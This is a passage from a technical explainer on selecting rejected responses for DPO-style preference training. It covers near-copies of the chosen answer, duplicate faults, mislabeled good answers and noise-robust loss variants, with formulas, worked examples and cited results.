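The InfoNCE loss normally includes many other negatives, so if the scores of the positive and its near-copy both drop relative to the rest, the loss rises and training corrects the drop. DPO compares only the two responses in a pair, so its loss doesn't correct a drop in both. Their lost probability shifts to other text, and the loss is the same whether that text is a better warning about chlorine or advice to mix the two products. This is why a near-copy that would help an encoder can harm a language model.

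### When a near-copy is the right reject

A near-copy of the chosen response is the right reject when the small difference is exactly what the model needs to learn and the rest of the text is good. For example, if the chosen response is a correct proof and the reject is a failed proof by another method, the model might learn to avoid that method or its writing style instead of the mistake. A copy of the correct proof with one wrong step avoids this problem because both responses share the same method and style. *DCRM* expresses a similar idea by relating a pair's reward margin to the distance between its responses, so a good pair has a large margin and a small distance.

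Cancellation helps here by keeping DPO from putting direct pressure on the correct steps before the mistake. The harm comes from the text after the mistake, which a developer can cut off. *Step-DPO*, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, treats the correct steps so far as part of the prompt and compares only a correct next step with an incorrect one. For the bleach question, the prompt would include everything up to "Use one," and the comparison would be between "rinse well" and "and then," with no shared ending left to lower the chosen response's probability.

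Such pairs are easy to make for mathematics. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Step-Controlled DPO, which generates solutions with an error at a step the developer picks. *GPO* (2025) concentrates training on the steps that matter most to the outcome, and its DPO version beat standard DPO on all seven reported scores, by one to seven points.

Another option is to keep the whole response but weight its tokens differently. *GAW-PO* (2026) multiplies each rejected token's term by a number between 0 and 1, with low values for tokens whose penalty seems likely to harm the preferred behavior. Deng, Ren and colleagues do something similar in GRPO. In one of their examples, the model had to count the odd primes below 30, and a wrong answer gave 8 instead of 9 because it left out 29. Their method reduced the penalty on words such as "odd," "prime" and "intersection," which were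 part of correct reasoning.

This raised every trained model's average score on five math benchmarks. The largest gain, from 33.9 to 36.3 on Qwen2.5-3B, is weak evidence because it came mostly from about five more correct answers on one small competition set, while scores on two of the larger benchmarks fell. In a more useful comparison, removing the wrong answers from training altogether lowered another model's average from 41.1 to 39.8. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* likewise recommends judging each token in a wrong answer individually rather than discarding the answer.

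Reducing the weight of shared tokens can go too far. *TD-DPO* (2026) trains models to avoid flattering agreement in conversations about autism therapy. Giving shared tokens zero weight in both responses lowered its main score from 92.3 to 87.9 and made the output longer and more repetitive. The paper attributes this to shared tokens anchoring the context. Another possible explanation is that lowering their weight only in the rejected response leaves a net upward push on them, which would help keep the chosen response likely. Removing them from both responses provides no such push for words in a shared beginning, because those already cancel in DPO.

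### Several near-copies in one group

Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a group contains several near-copies of the chosen response, but the earlier formulas allow a prediction. Under the softmax loss, one small step changes the chosen response by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g_i \rangle\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_i$ is the gradient of reject $i$'s log-probability and $w_i$ is its downward weight. The effects of the near-copies add up. At the start of training, their weights total 0.5 with one near-copy, 0.75 with three and 0.88 with seven. If each would lower the chosen response by a similar amount alone, seven would lower it less than twice as fast as one.

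The larger problem would appear later in training. Near-copies move with the chosen response, so their implicit rewards stay close to its reward while those of other rejects fall. If the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0, two near-copies have −0.2 and the dangerous reject A has −3, the softmax loss would put 97% of its downward push on the near-copies, and the all-pairs loss would put 95% there. The mean-margin loss weights all rejects equally, so it would put two thirds of its push on the near-copies.

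Other kinds of rejected responses could still help, as extra negatives do in contrastive learning. If probability moved from the chosen response and its near-copies towards A, A's implicit reward would rise, increasing its weight in the loss. Training on a pair containing only the chosen response and C would not correct this shift. Near-copies with different mistakes might be more useful than copies of the same mistake, since each would raise the chosen response's probability at a different point.

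A developer could test this by keeping the chosen responses and the number of rejects fixed, and replacing zero, one, two or all of the rejects with near-copies. They could then measure the log-probability of the chosen responses to see whether displacement grows with the number of near-copies, and sample new answers from each trained model to see which responses became more likely.

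## Rejected responses that are nearly the same as each other

A model tends to answer a question badly in the same few ways, so ten rejected responses from one model may contain only two or three distinct faults. The near-duplicates add no new faults, but they change how strongly training pushes against each fault.

### Why ten samples contain so few faults

Suppose 80% of a model's bad answers to the bleach question leave out the rinse, 15% recommend mixing the two products and 5% dodge the question. If fault $f$ makes up a share $p_f$ of the bad answers, the expected number of distinct faults among $K$ independent rejects is

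$$\sum_f \big(1 - (1-p_f)^K\big)$$

This gives 2.2 faults for ten rejects and 2.6 for twenty. Doubling the group mostly adds more answers without the rinse.

Real answers can be this uneven. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and 35 others were rarer.

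For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models. They counted two answers as distinct if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers per prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8 and Llama 3.1 8B 5.2. These models are old now. The prompts invited variety (one asked for a riddle), so factual questions may produce even fewer distinct answers.

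Models also repeat their wrong answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each multiple-choice question eight times, with the options in different orders. It got 1,079 questions wrong at least once and picked 1,676 distinct wrong options across them, or about 1.6 per question. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in 13% of incorrect cases a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, nearly always in all 20 runs.

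Sampling rejected responses from several models makes them somewhat less alike. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. But *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, found that when several models get a question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong option. Using more models also brings back the risk that DPO learns their writing styles.

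### How copies change the weights

If reject A, which recommends mixing, reject C, which leaves out the rinse, and the chosen response all have an implicit reward of 0, the softmax loss gives each reject a weight of one third. If C then appears four times in slightly different words, the denominator has six equal terms instead of three. The copies of C together have a weight of four sixths, and A's weight falls to one sixth. This halves the push against A, even though A is just as dangerous as before.

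As long as the copies' implicit rewards move together, $n$ copies act like a single reject with a higher implicit reward:

$$n\,e^{r} = e^{\,r + \log n}$$

In the softmax loss, four copies of C have the same effect as adding $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to C's implicit reward, so the loss pushes harder on C's fault than on A's until C's implicit reward is 1.39 below A's. At $\beta = 0.1$, C's log-probability has to fall 13.9 further than A's to reach that point. The all-pairs loss also starts with a four-to-one split between C and A but moves away from it as C's implicit reward falls, while the mean-margin loss keeps that split throughout.

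### Repetition that comes from the model or from the method

Repetition among rejected responses is often harmless when it reflects how often the model makes each mistake. If the model leaves out the rinse four times as often as it recommends mixing, penalizing that mistake four times as much efficiently reduces the total number of bad answers.

Removing this kind of repetition can also change what the model learns. When chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $p$ and $q$, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $(p/q)^{1/\beta}$. Suppose faults A and C occasionally appear in the chosen responses, equally often. If a developer changes the ratio of C to A among the rejected responses from 4:1 to 1:1, the ideal odds of C relative to A become $4^{1/\beta}$ times as high, or four times at $\beta = 1$. If neither fault ever appears among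 the chosen responses, the ideal probability of each is zero at either ratio, and the ratio only affects how quickly training gets there.

Repetition is more of a problem when the developer's method creates it. One cause is sampling at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words even more often. Suppose a single word determines which of two mistakes a model makes, and in normal use it makes the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. At a temperature of 0.25, the split becomes 84% to 16%, so the rejected responses overstate how often the model normally makes the first mistake.

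Asking a model to write faulty answers can also produce rejected responses that are nearly the same. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), five models wrote deliberately incorrect programs. The average edit distance between programs for the same task was about 25 to 40 for GPT-4o, depending on the prompt, and usually above 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Edit distance measures differences in text, so it may not show when differently written programs contain the same bug. Still, the results suggest that the variety of generated faults depends on the generator and the prompt, and may have little to do with the mistakes made by the model being trained.

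Augmentation, which makes new examples by altering existing ones, is another cause. LPOI, a method for models that handle images and text, makes its negatives by altering one image. During the review of *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, its developers called such images "homologous variants" with little variety in meaning. A developer can check for these problems by sampling new answers at the temperature users will get and comparing how often each fault appears in those answers and in the rejected responses.

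### Taking one reject from each cluster

Selecting the lowest-scoring responses can create repetition as well, because the worst answers often share a fault. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, compared this approach with two that look for variety. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model and used the best as the chosen response. They then picked the rejects in one of three ways:

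- BottomK takes the $k$ lowest-scoring responses.
- Coreset groups the responses into $k$ clusters by the similarity of their embeddings, then takes the lowest-scoring response in each cluster.
- Opt-Select looks for $k$ rejects such that every low-scoring response is close to at least one of them.

Opt-Select minimizes

$$\sum_{i} e^{\bar s - s_i} \min_{j \in S} \|e_i - e_j\|$$

where $S$ is the set of rejects, $e_i$ is the embedding of response $i$, $s_i$ is its reward score and $\bar s$ is the average score. The exponential gives bad responses more influence. If four bad answers leave out the rinse and one recommends mixing, two rejects with the same fault leave the other fault far from any reject, while one reject of each kind leaves both covered.

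| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.4 | 26.9 |
| Best versus worst | 47.6 | 34.6 |
| BottomK | 50.8 | 35.3 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 39.4 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 |

Coreset did best on both benchmarks, although Gupta and colleagues prove that Opt-Select is optimal under their assumptions. One assumption is that lowering the probability of a response also lowers the probability of similar responses. Their proof exempts the chosen response from this effect, but in practice, training against near-copies of the chosen response lowers its probability too.

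Coreset's lead over BottomK is only 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which could be chance. Its 4.1-point lead on Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions, is more convincing. However, variety may not fully explain Coreset's lead. BottomK picks the lowest-scoring responses, so Coreset's rejects score at least as high on average and are usually harder by reward score. In the earlier experiments on reward levels, the very worst responses made poor rejects, so Coreset may have gained partly by avoiding them. To separate the two explanations, a developer could compare Coreset with rejects that have the same scores but come from a single cluster.

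### Choosing images that differ in separate features

MISP-DPO, the method in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, selects varied wrong images for the same response text. The model learns to give that text a higher probability with the correct image than with the wrong ones. If the only wrong image shows a green apple, the model might learn to avoid green but still fail to reject images with a pear or the wrong background.

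The method combines each image's embedding with the prompt's, then represents each wrong image by the difference between its combined embedding and the correct image's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input using a few active features, breaks this difference into features that may correspond to object, color or layout. The method scores each wrong image by how strongly it activates these features and how poorly the autoencoder reconstructs the difference. It then selects images one at a time, adding a bonus to each remaining image's score for being unlike those already selected.

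Compared with three random images, three selected images lowered the rate of invented details on MMHal-Bench for all three models tested:

| Model | Random images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 16.7% | 13.5% |

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so these differences amount to three to five answers per model. On HallusionBench, selection raised overall accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On MMVP, a test of fine visual details, the 3B model scored higher with random images (74.3%) than with selected ones (72.0%).

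Replacing the selected images with random ones changes the feature scores as well as the variety. During review, the developers added ablations that changed the loss or the type of training data, but none that removed only the bonus for variety. The evidence that selection helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that variety itself helps.

### Measuring variety with a determinant

MASS-DPO, a 2026 method, picks a subset of rejects using the determinant of a Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how precisely a set of comparisons pins down the model's parameters. In a simplified version, each reject has a vector $v_i$ that describes what comparing it with the chosen response can teach, and the matrix is

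$$M = \sum_i v_i v_i^\top$$

Suppose the first coordinate stands for remembering the rinse and the second for not recommending mixing. Two copies of C both have the vector (1, 0), while A has (0, 1). The two possible pairs of rejects give

$$M_{C,C} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{C,A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first determinant is $2 \times 0 = 0$ and the second is $1 \times 1 = 1$. The copies provide twice as much information about the rinse but none about mixing, so a method that maximizes the determinant would choose C and A. For two vectors, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram they form. If the second rejected response were (0.8, 0.6), which mostly repeats what C teaches, the determinant would be 0.36.

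A language model has far more parameters than a group has rejected responses, so the determinant of the full matrix would always be zero. A common solution is to add a small constant to the diagonal. Adding 0.1 changes the two determinants to 0.21 and 1.21, which keeps them in the same order.

The determinant also grows with the length of the vectors. In the two-vector example, doubling the length of one vector quadruples the determinant. A garbled response that resembles nothing else could therefore look very informative, even if the model would almost never produce it. Clustering has the same weakness, because an odd response can form its own cluster. A developer should filter out broken responses before selecting for variety.

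### Removing copies, weighting clusters or keeping frequencies

Developers don't need a selection method to deal with repetition. They can keep the natural frequencies, remove copies, or keep every reject and give each cluster the same total weight. To weight clusters equally under the softmax loss, they would divide each reject's exponential by the number of rejects in its cluster. The table shows the starting weights when C's fault appears four times and A's once:

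| Choice | C's fault | A's fault | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep natural frequencies | 4/6 | 1/6 | The rejects reflect how often the model makes each mistake, and common mistakes deserve more correction |
| Remove copies | 1/3 | 1/3 | The extra copies contain nothing worth learning |
| Weight clusters equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | The clusters match the faults, and each fault matters equally |

Removing near-copies saves computation, but keeping several wordings of the same fault may help the model learn to avoid the fault rather than one phrasing of it. Weighting each cluster equally keeps all the wordings, but it also gives a cluster with one rejected response as much influence as a cluster with nine, so a single mislabeled response could receive a large share of the total weight.

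When rejected responses are sampled from the model being trained, keeping near-duplicates at their natural frequency is a sensible default, while copies made by augmentation can safely be removed. Neither rule accounts for how much harm a fault does, so a developer may want to give extra weight to faults that are rare but dangerous. For example, recommending chlorine gas should get more than a sixth of the training weight even if the model rarely does it.

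Embedding similarity is a poor way to decide which rejected responses to remove. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. A cutoff at 0.8 would therefore remove some responses with distinct faults. It could also treat an answer with "rinse well" and one without it as copies, although those two words can be the only difference the model needs to learn. Matching nearly identical text is a safer way to find copies, and a judge that reads the responses is better for grouping them by fault.

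### Estimating the effective number of rejects

The effective number of rejects is the number of equally common faults that would be as varied as the group. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same measure for metaphors, taking the exponential of the entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_f p_f \log p_f\Big)$$

The effective number of faults in a group of rejected responses is the exponential of the entropy of the fault frequencies. Two equally common faults have an effective number of 2. Five rejected responses, four with one fault and one with another, have an effective number of 1.65. If a model's faults occur 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, their effective number is 1.8, however many responses the developer samples.

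To estimate how many distinct faults the rejected responses contain, a developer could sample about 30 responses to each of 100 prompts, keep the bad ones, and ask a judge whether the two responses in each pair are worse than the chosen response for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by checking each new response against one random member of each existing group. Their classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time, so a person should check a sample of the groupings. Small samples tend to give estimates that are too low because they miss rare faults.

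The share of the most common fault is also worth reporting, because different patterns of faults can give the same effective number. Answers with several faults need careful handling. In the metaphor data, Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.2 when they counted every comparison, but 1.9 when they left out responses that offered several metaphors to choose from.

Estimates of how varied responses are can be misleading if they rely only on embeddings. Effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings spread in. By this measure, time was among the most varied of 12 metaphor topics, although most answers about it used the same river metaphor, because the small differences between those answers pointed in many directions. Rejected responses that paraphrase a single fault could also appear varied for this reason.

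A different estimate applies to noise in training. If the gradients from any two rejects have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $K$ of them reduces noise as much as

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent rejects would. With a correlation of 0.5, eight rejects are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number is worth more than two. This strengthens the case for drawing a different reject on each pass, which also keeps the natural frequencies.

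## Rejected responses that were good answers

Good responses mislabeled as rejected, such as the valid warning in reject B, are common in preference data. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage, and these differ mainly in what they assume about the errors.

### Where mislabeled rejects come from

Human annotators hurry, misread, or lack the knowledge to see which response is right. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish reversed comparisons, where the annotator preferred the worse response, from tied ones, where the interface forced an arbitrary choice. A reversed pair teaches the model to prefer the worse response. A tied pair, like the one in which B was rejected, teaches it an arbitrary preference, such as for "can damage your lungs" over "a toxic gas."

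Reward models and language-model judges add systematic errors to preference labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, mention length and confident wording as surface features that distort labels. If a judge favors long answers, it will reject good short ones throughout the dataset.

For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic checker, which can fail to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The answer key can also be wrong. In one study the survey covers, researchers created deliberately wrong labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of those answers were correct.

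Many prompts also have several right answers. If a dataset allows only one chosen response per prompt, every other good answer must be either rejected or left out. Best-versus-worst pairing mostly avoids rejecting good answers because it takes the reject from the bottom of the group. A developer who uses more of the group takes rejects from higher in the ranking, towards answers like B.

### Measured error rates

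*PORT* (2026) cites studies that found errors in 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. The estimates may differ partly because the sources define errors differently when two responses are close in quality.

The numbers are more reliable for mathematics and science, because people can check whether an answer is right. The figures below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, except those for WebInstruct-Verified, a varied set of questions. Those come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which tested three rule-based checkers on that set.

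| Judge | Correct answers it rejected |
|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers, mathematics | 7–14% on average |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% |
| Rule-based checkers, WebInstruct-Verified | 42–65% |
| Language model as checker, MATH-500 | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% |

These are shares of the correct answers, but a developer needs to know what share of the rejects are correct. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a share $R$ of correct answers and no wrong ones, that share is

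$$\frac{p(1-R)}{p(1-R) + (1-p)}$$

If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers ($R = 0.9$) and rejects every wrong one, correct answers make up 9% of the rejects for a model that is right half the time, 29% for one that is right 80% of the time and 66% for one that is right 95% of the time. As a model improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so the checker's mistakes make up more of the rejects.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in a large math dataset four times, and collected the 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker marked wrong. Two language models then judged those responses again, and both called 38.5% of them correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the responses that both models had called correct and disagreed with one. The checker's mistakes were most often caused by ordinary words in the answer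 or the answer key, formatting, and differences in notation. A developer who used the responses this checker marked wrong as rejected responses would train against correct answers more than a third of the time.

### The chance that a group contains a mislabeled reject

If each reject has an independent chance $\epsilon$ of being mislabeled, a group of $K$ contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^K$$

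At $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives the 10% for one reject and 57% for eight mentioned earlier, and 79% for fifteen.

In practice, a checker's errors are correlated, because answers to the same problem tend to share whatever confuses the checker. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight answers to one problem, though they note that the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. If errors were independent and averaged 10%, a group of eight rejects would have a 57% chance of containing at least one mislabeled answer, and each affected group would contain 1.4 on average. If the error rate instead varies between prompts according to a beta distribution with the same average and that correlation, the chance falls to about 23%, but each affected group contains 3.4 mislabeled answers on average. Dropping whole prompts that confuse the checker, such as those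 with an answer key written in words, would therefore remove many errors.

### How much of the push goes to a mislabeled reject

A mislabeled reject can have far more influence than its share of the rejects would suggest. Suppose one of a group's eight rejects is mislabeled, and both it and the chosen response have an implicit reward of 0. The table shows the mislabeled reject's share of the downward push as training lowers the implicit rewards of the seven true rejects.

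| Implicit reward of the true rejects | Softmax | All-pairs | Mean-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| −2 | 51% | 37% | 12.5% |
| −4 | 89% | 80% | 12.5% |

With the true rejects at −2, the softmax denominator contains 1 for the mislabeled reject and $7e^{-2} \approx 0.95$ for the other seven, so the mislabeled one gets about half the push. As the model learns to avoid real faults, a larger share of its remaining training goes into suppressing the good answer. The example assumes that the good answer keeps up with the chosen response. In practice, the loss will also lower the good answer, but the features it shares with the chosen response slow its fall.

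Selecting hard rejects can raise the share of mislabeled responses in the training data. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rejects, 100 are mislabeled, and 60 of those are among the hardest 100 by reward score. A developer who trains only on the hardest 100 has a 60% error rate, compared with 4.4% for the other 900. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker with errors about as concentrated, although they measure the difficulty of the problem rather than of the reject. The checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

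The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow reinforcement learning, while errors tied to a feature of the answer can do lasting damage. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, errors that partly depended on an answer's format lowered a Llama model's score on ARC-C, a science test, from 73.9 to 43.9. For the bleach question, a judge that made occasional mistakes would do less harm than one that always marked down warnings beginning "No, never."

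### The correction from contrastive learning

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for false negatives without labels, using the same kind of subtraction as the hard-negative method described earlier. If a random example shares the anchor's class with probability $\rho$, they estimate what a true negative would contribute to the loss on average by subtracting the contribution of the positive, which stands in for the false negatives:

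$$g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau} - \rho\, e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}\right),\; e^{-1/\tau}\right\}$$

The corrected loss replaces the sum over negatives in InfoNCE with $Kg$. The lower limit $e^{-1/\tau}$ is the smallest value the average could have, and it keeps the estimate from going negative.

The correction raised the accuracy of the standard method, SimCLR, by 4.26 percentage points on STL10. On ImageNet-100, where a random example shares the anchor's class only about 1% of the time, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. The correction also improved results on four of six sentence tasks. Using more than one positive per anchor improved the estimate and raised accuracy further.

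The formula assumes that negatives are random draws. Text-search systems break this assumption when they use highly ranked passages as negatives, because a search is designed to rank relevant passages highly, whether or not anyone has labeled them.

### Why the correction does not carry over directly

We can apply the formula to the eight rejects above, using exponentiated implicit rewards in place of exponentiated similarities. The average over the rejects is $1.947/8 = 0.243$. With $\rho = 1/8$, subtracting $\rho$ times the chosen response's value of 1 leaves 0.118, and dividing by $7/8$ gives 0.135. This is exactly $e^{-2}$, the value for a true reject, so the correction removes the mislabeled reject's contribution.

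The correction still pushes the mislabeled reject down. The gradient lowers every reject in proportion to its exponentiated score, so the mislabeled one keeps its 51% share of the downward push. Its weight rises from 0.34 to 0.55 because the corrected denominator is smaller. The correction compensates by pushing the chosen response up harder, with a weight of 1.07 instead of 0.66.

This works in Chuang and colleagues' setting because every member of a class is sometimes the positive, so over many draws the extra push up cancels the mistaken push down. But B is rejected on every pass. The extra push goes to the chosen response's wording, so B benefits only to the extent that the two responses are similar.

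Rejects are also seldom drawn at random, so the good answers among them are not typical good answers, and the chosen response is usually the best of its group. The error rate varies between prompts too. Even for images and text, *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) replaces the single rate $\rho$ with one for each sample. A developer could come closer to the original conditions by using random samples as rejects and several known good answers as positives, but anyone who has identified several good answers can leave them out of the rejects.

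### Avoiding the single hardest reject

Recommender systems cannot avoid mislabeled rejects, because a user may never have seen an item they didn't click. RoDPO, the method in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, deals with this by drawing rejects at random from a pool of likely items. On Amazon toy purchases, the recommender's ranking score rose from 0.0495 without DPO to 0.0521 with a pool of 50. Pools of 10, 20 and 100 items did less well. Using the single most likely item as the reject barely beat using a random one, and both scored within 0.0004 of the version without DPO.

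If the top item is one the user would have wanted, a rule that always uses the top item as the reject penalizes it on every pass until the ranking changes, while a random draw from a pool of 50 picks it 2% of the time. Such mislabeled rejects are plausible because the catalog has 11,924 items and users average fewer than nine recorded interactions. However, the experiment did not measure how many rejects were mislabeled, and the pool also gives each user more varied rejects, which could help by itself.

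Rejects in language tasks can also be correct, although the same work calls them "strictly incorrect" in contrast to those in recommendation. More than a third of the rejects in the mathematics data that Xu and colleagues examined were correct, even though correctness is easiest to define in mathematics. In open-ended conversation, a response can lose a comparison without being wrong. Language data do have the advantage that a judge has usually looked at the reject, whereas in recommendation nobody has asked the user about an unseen toy. The lesson from RoDPO still applies to language tasks, since MC-PO also did better by sampling rejects.

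### Five ways to treat suspect labels

Other methods leave the choice of rejects alone and change how training treats the labels.

| Method | Assumption about the errors | Effect on the pair with reject B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected DPO | Every label has the same, known chance of being wrong | The same as on any other pair |
| Relabeling | A partly trained model is usually right when it contradicts a label | Keeps, weakens or reverses the preference |
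| Distributionally robust DPO | Recorded preferences may be off by a limited amount | Can hold the margin near zero |
| Filtering | Pairs that a trained model gets wrong or barely separates are unreliable | May drop the pair |
| Explicit ties | A judge can recognize equally good responses | Trains towards a margin of zero |

### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being reversed. Write $m$ for the implicit margin on a pair. The noise-corrected loss, called robust DPO or rDPO, is

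$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Averaged over the random reversals, it equals the DPO loss on correct labels. Because $-\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + m$, it simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = -\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\, m$$

Compared with DPO, this adds a constant push towards the labeled preference, even when the label is wrong. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the extra push is 0.125. Random reversals make preferences look weaker than they are. If one response is always better but a tenth of the labels are wrong, it appears to win 90% of the time, and DPO would settle at a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. The extra push corrects for this on average, because there are nine correct labels for every wrong one. But on a single correct pair the loss has no minimum, so a model that memorizes its data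 can widen the margin without limit.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) also uses $\epsilon$ but has the opposite effect. It mixes the loss on the recorded label with a little of the loss on the reversed one, which adds $+\epsilon m$ to the DPO loss. The gradient on a pair reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and reverses beyond that. cDPO therefore keeps the model from becoming too confident in any label, but does not correct the average.

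### Relabeling suspect pairs

Neither formula identifies which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues try to do this with RW-DPO, which gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model thinks the recorded preference is right with probability $P$, the loss uses the negative logarithm of

$$wP + (1-w)(1-P)$$

At $w = 1$ this is DPO, at $w = 0.5$ the pair has no effect, and at $w = 0$ the label is reversed. RW-DPO starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and training the model. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label.

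Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO treats each pair as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied cases. It compares the pair's implicit margin with the running average for the dataset. Pairs well above the average count mostly as clean, pairs well below it mostly as flipped, and pairs near it get some weight as ties. The loss mixes DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero.

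Luo and colleagues compared these methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, reversing known shares of the labels at random. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true error rate. The table shows win rates against a model trained by DPO on the unaltered labels, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
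| cDPO | | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The noise correction recovered only part of the loss, even though its assumption held exactly. The two relabeling methods did not get worse as the share of wrong labels rose.

Luo and colleagues' measurements show that neither method reliably found and repaired the wrong labels. PLC-DPO corrected reversed pairs only in proportion to their share of the data. RW-DPO did better than chance, but it flagged only 30% to 31% of the reversed pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat DPO on data with no deliberately reversed labels. Errors already in UltraFeedback could explain that gain, but the methods may also help in a way that has little to do with repairing labels, such as by restraining the model on every pair whose label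 seems doubtful.

Cho and colleagues' diagnostics are more favorable to PLC-DPO. With 20% of labels corrupted, a corrupted pair received a higher flip weight than an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time. Removing the flipped case lowered the average win rate against DPO on four benchmarks from 59.0 to 51.6, while removing the tied case lowered it only to 57.6. But the method appears to treat too many pairs as suspect. On Qwen2.5-7B, the flipped case took up 26.5% of the total weight when Cho and colleagues had corrupted only 5% of the labels. One likely reason is that a pair counts as suspect if its margin is below average, even if the model's ranking matches the label.

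There is also a limit to what any such method can detect. Luo and colleagues show that, if a label is equally likely to be correct or reversed and the true reward gap is $\Delta$, even someone who knows the gap will misclassify a single label with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|\Delta|}}$$

The chance that a judge prefers the weaker response is 2% at a gap of 4 and 12% at a gap of 2, and it rises to 50% as the gap closes. If one label in ten is reversed and judges prefer $a$ to $b$ 88% of the time (a gap of 2), a recorded preference for $b$ has a 45% chance of being a reversed label and a 55% chance of being an honest minority judgment. In simulations where all the reversed labels had a gap of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of them and under 1% of the correct labels. Relabeling therefore suits blunders such as preferring reject A, but there is little evidence for it to use when a good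 answer narrowly lost.

### Distributionally robust DPO

Another approach is to train against the worst case within some range of possible data. Dr.DPO applies this to the whole distribution of pairs. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that this is too cautious, because the prompts and responses are known and only the preference between them is in doubt. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts with a soft label $q$, the estimated probability that the first response is better. It then moves $q$ by up to

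$$\sqrt{\delta\, q(1-q)}$$

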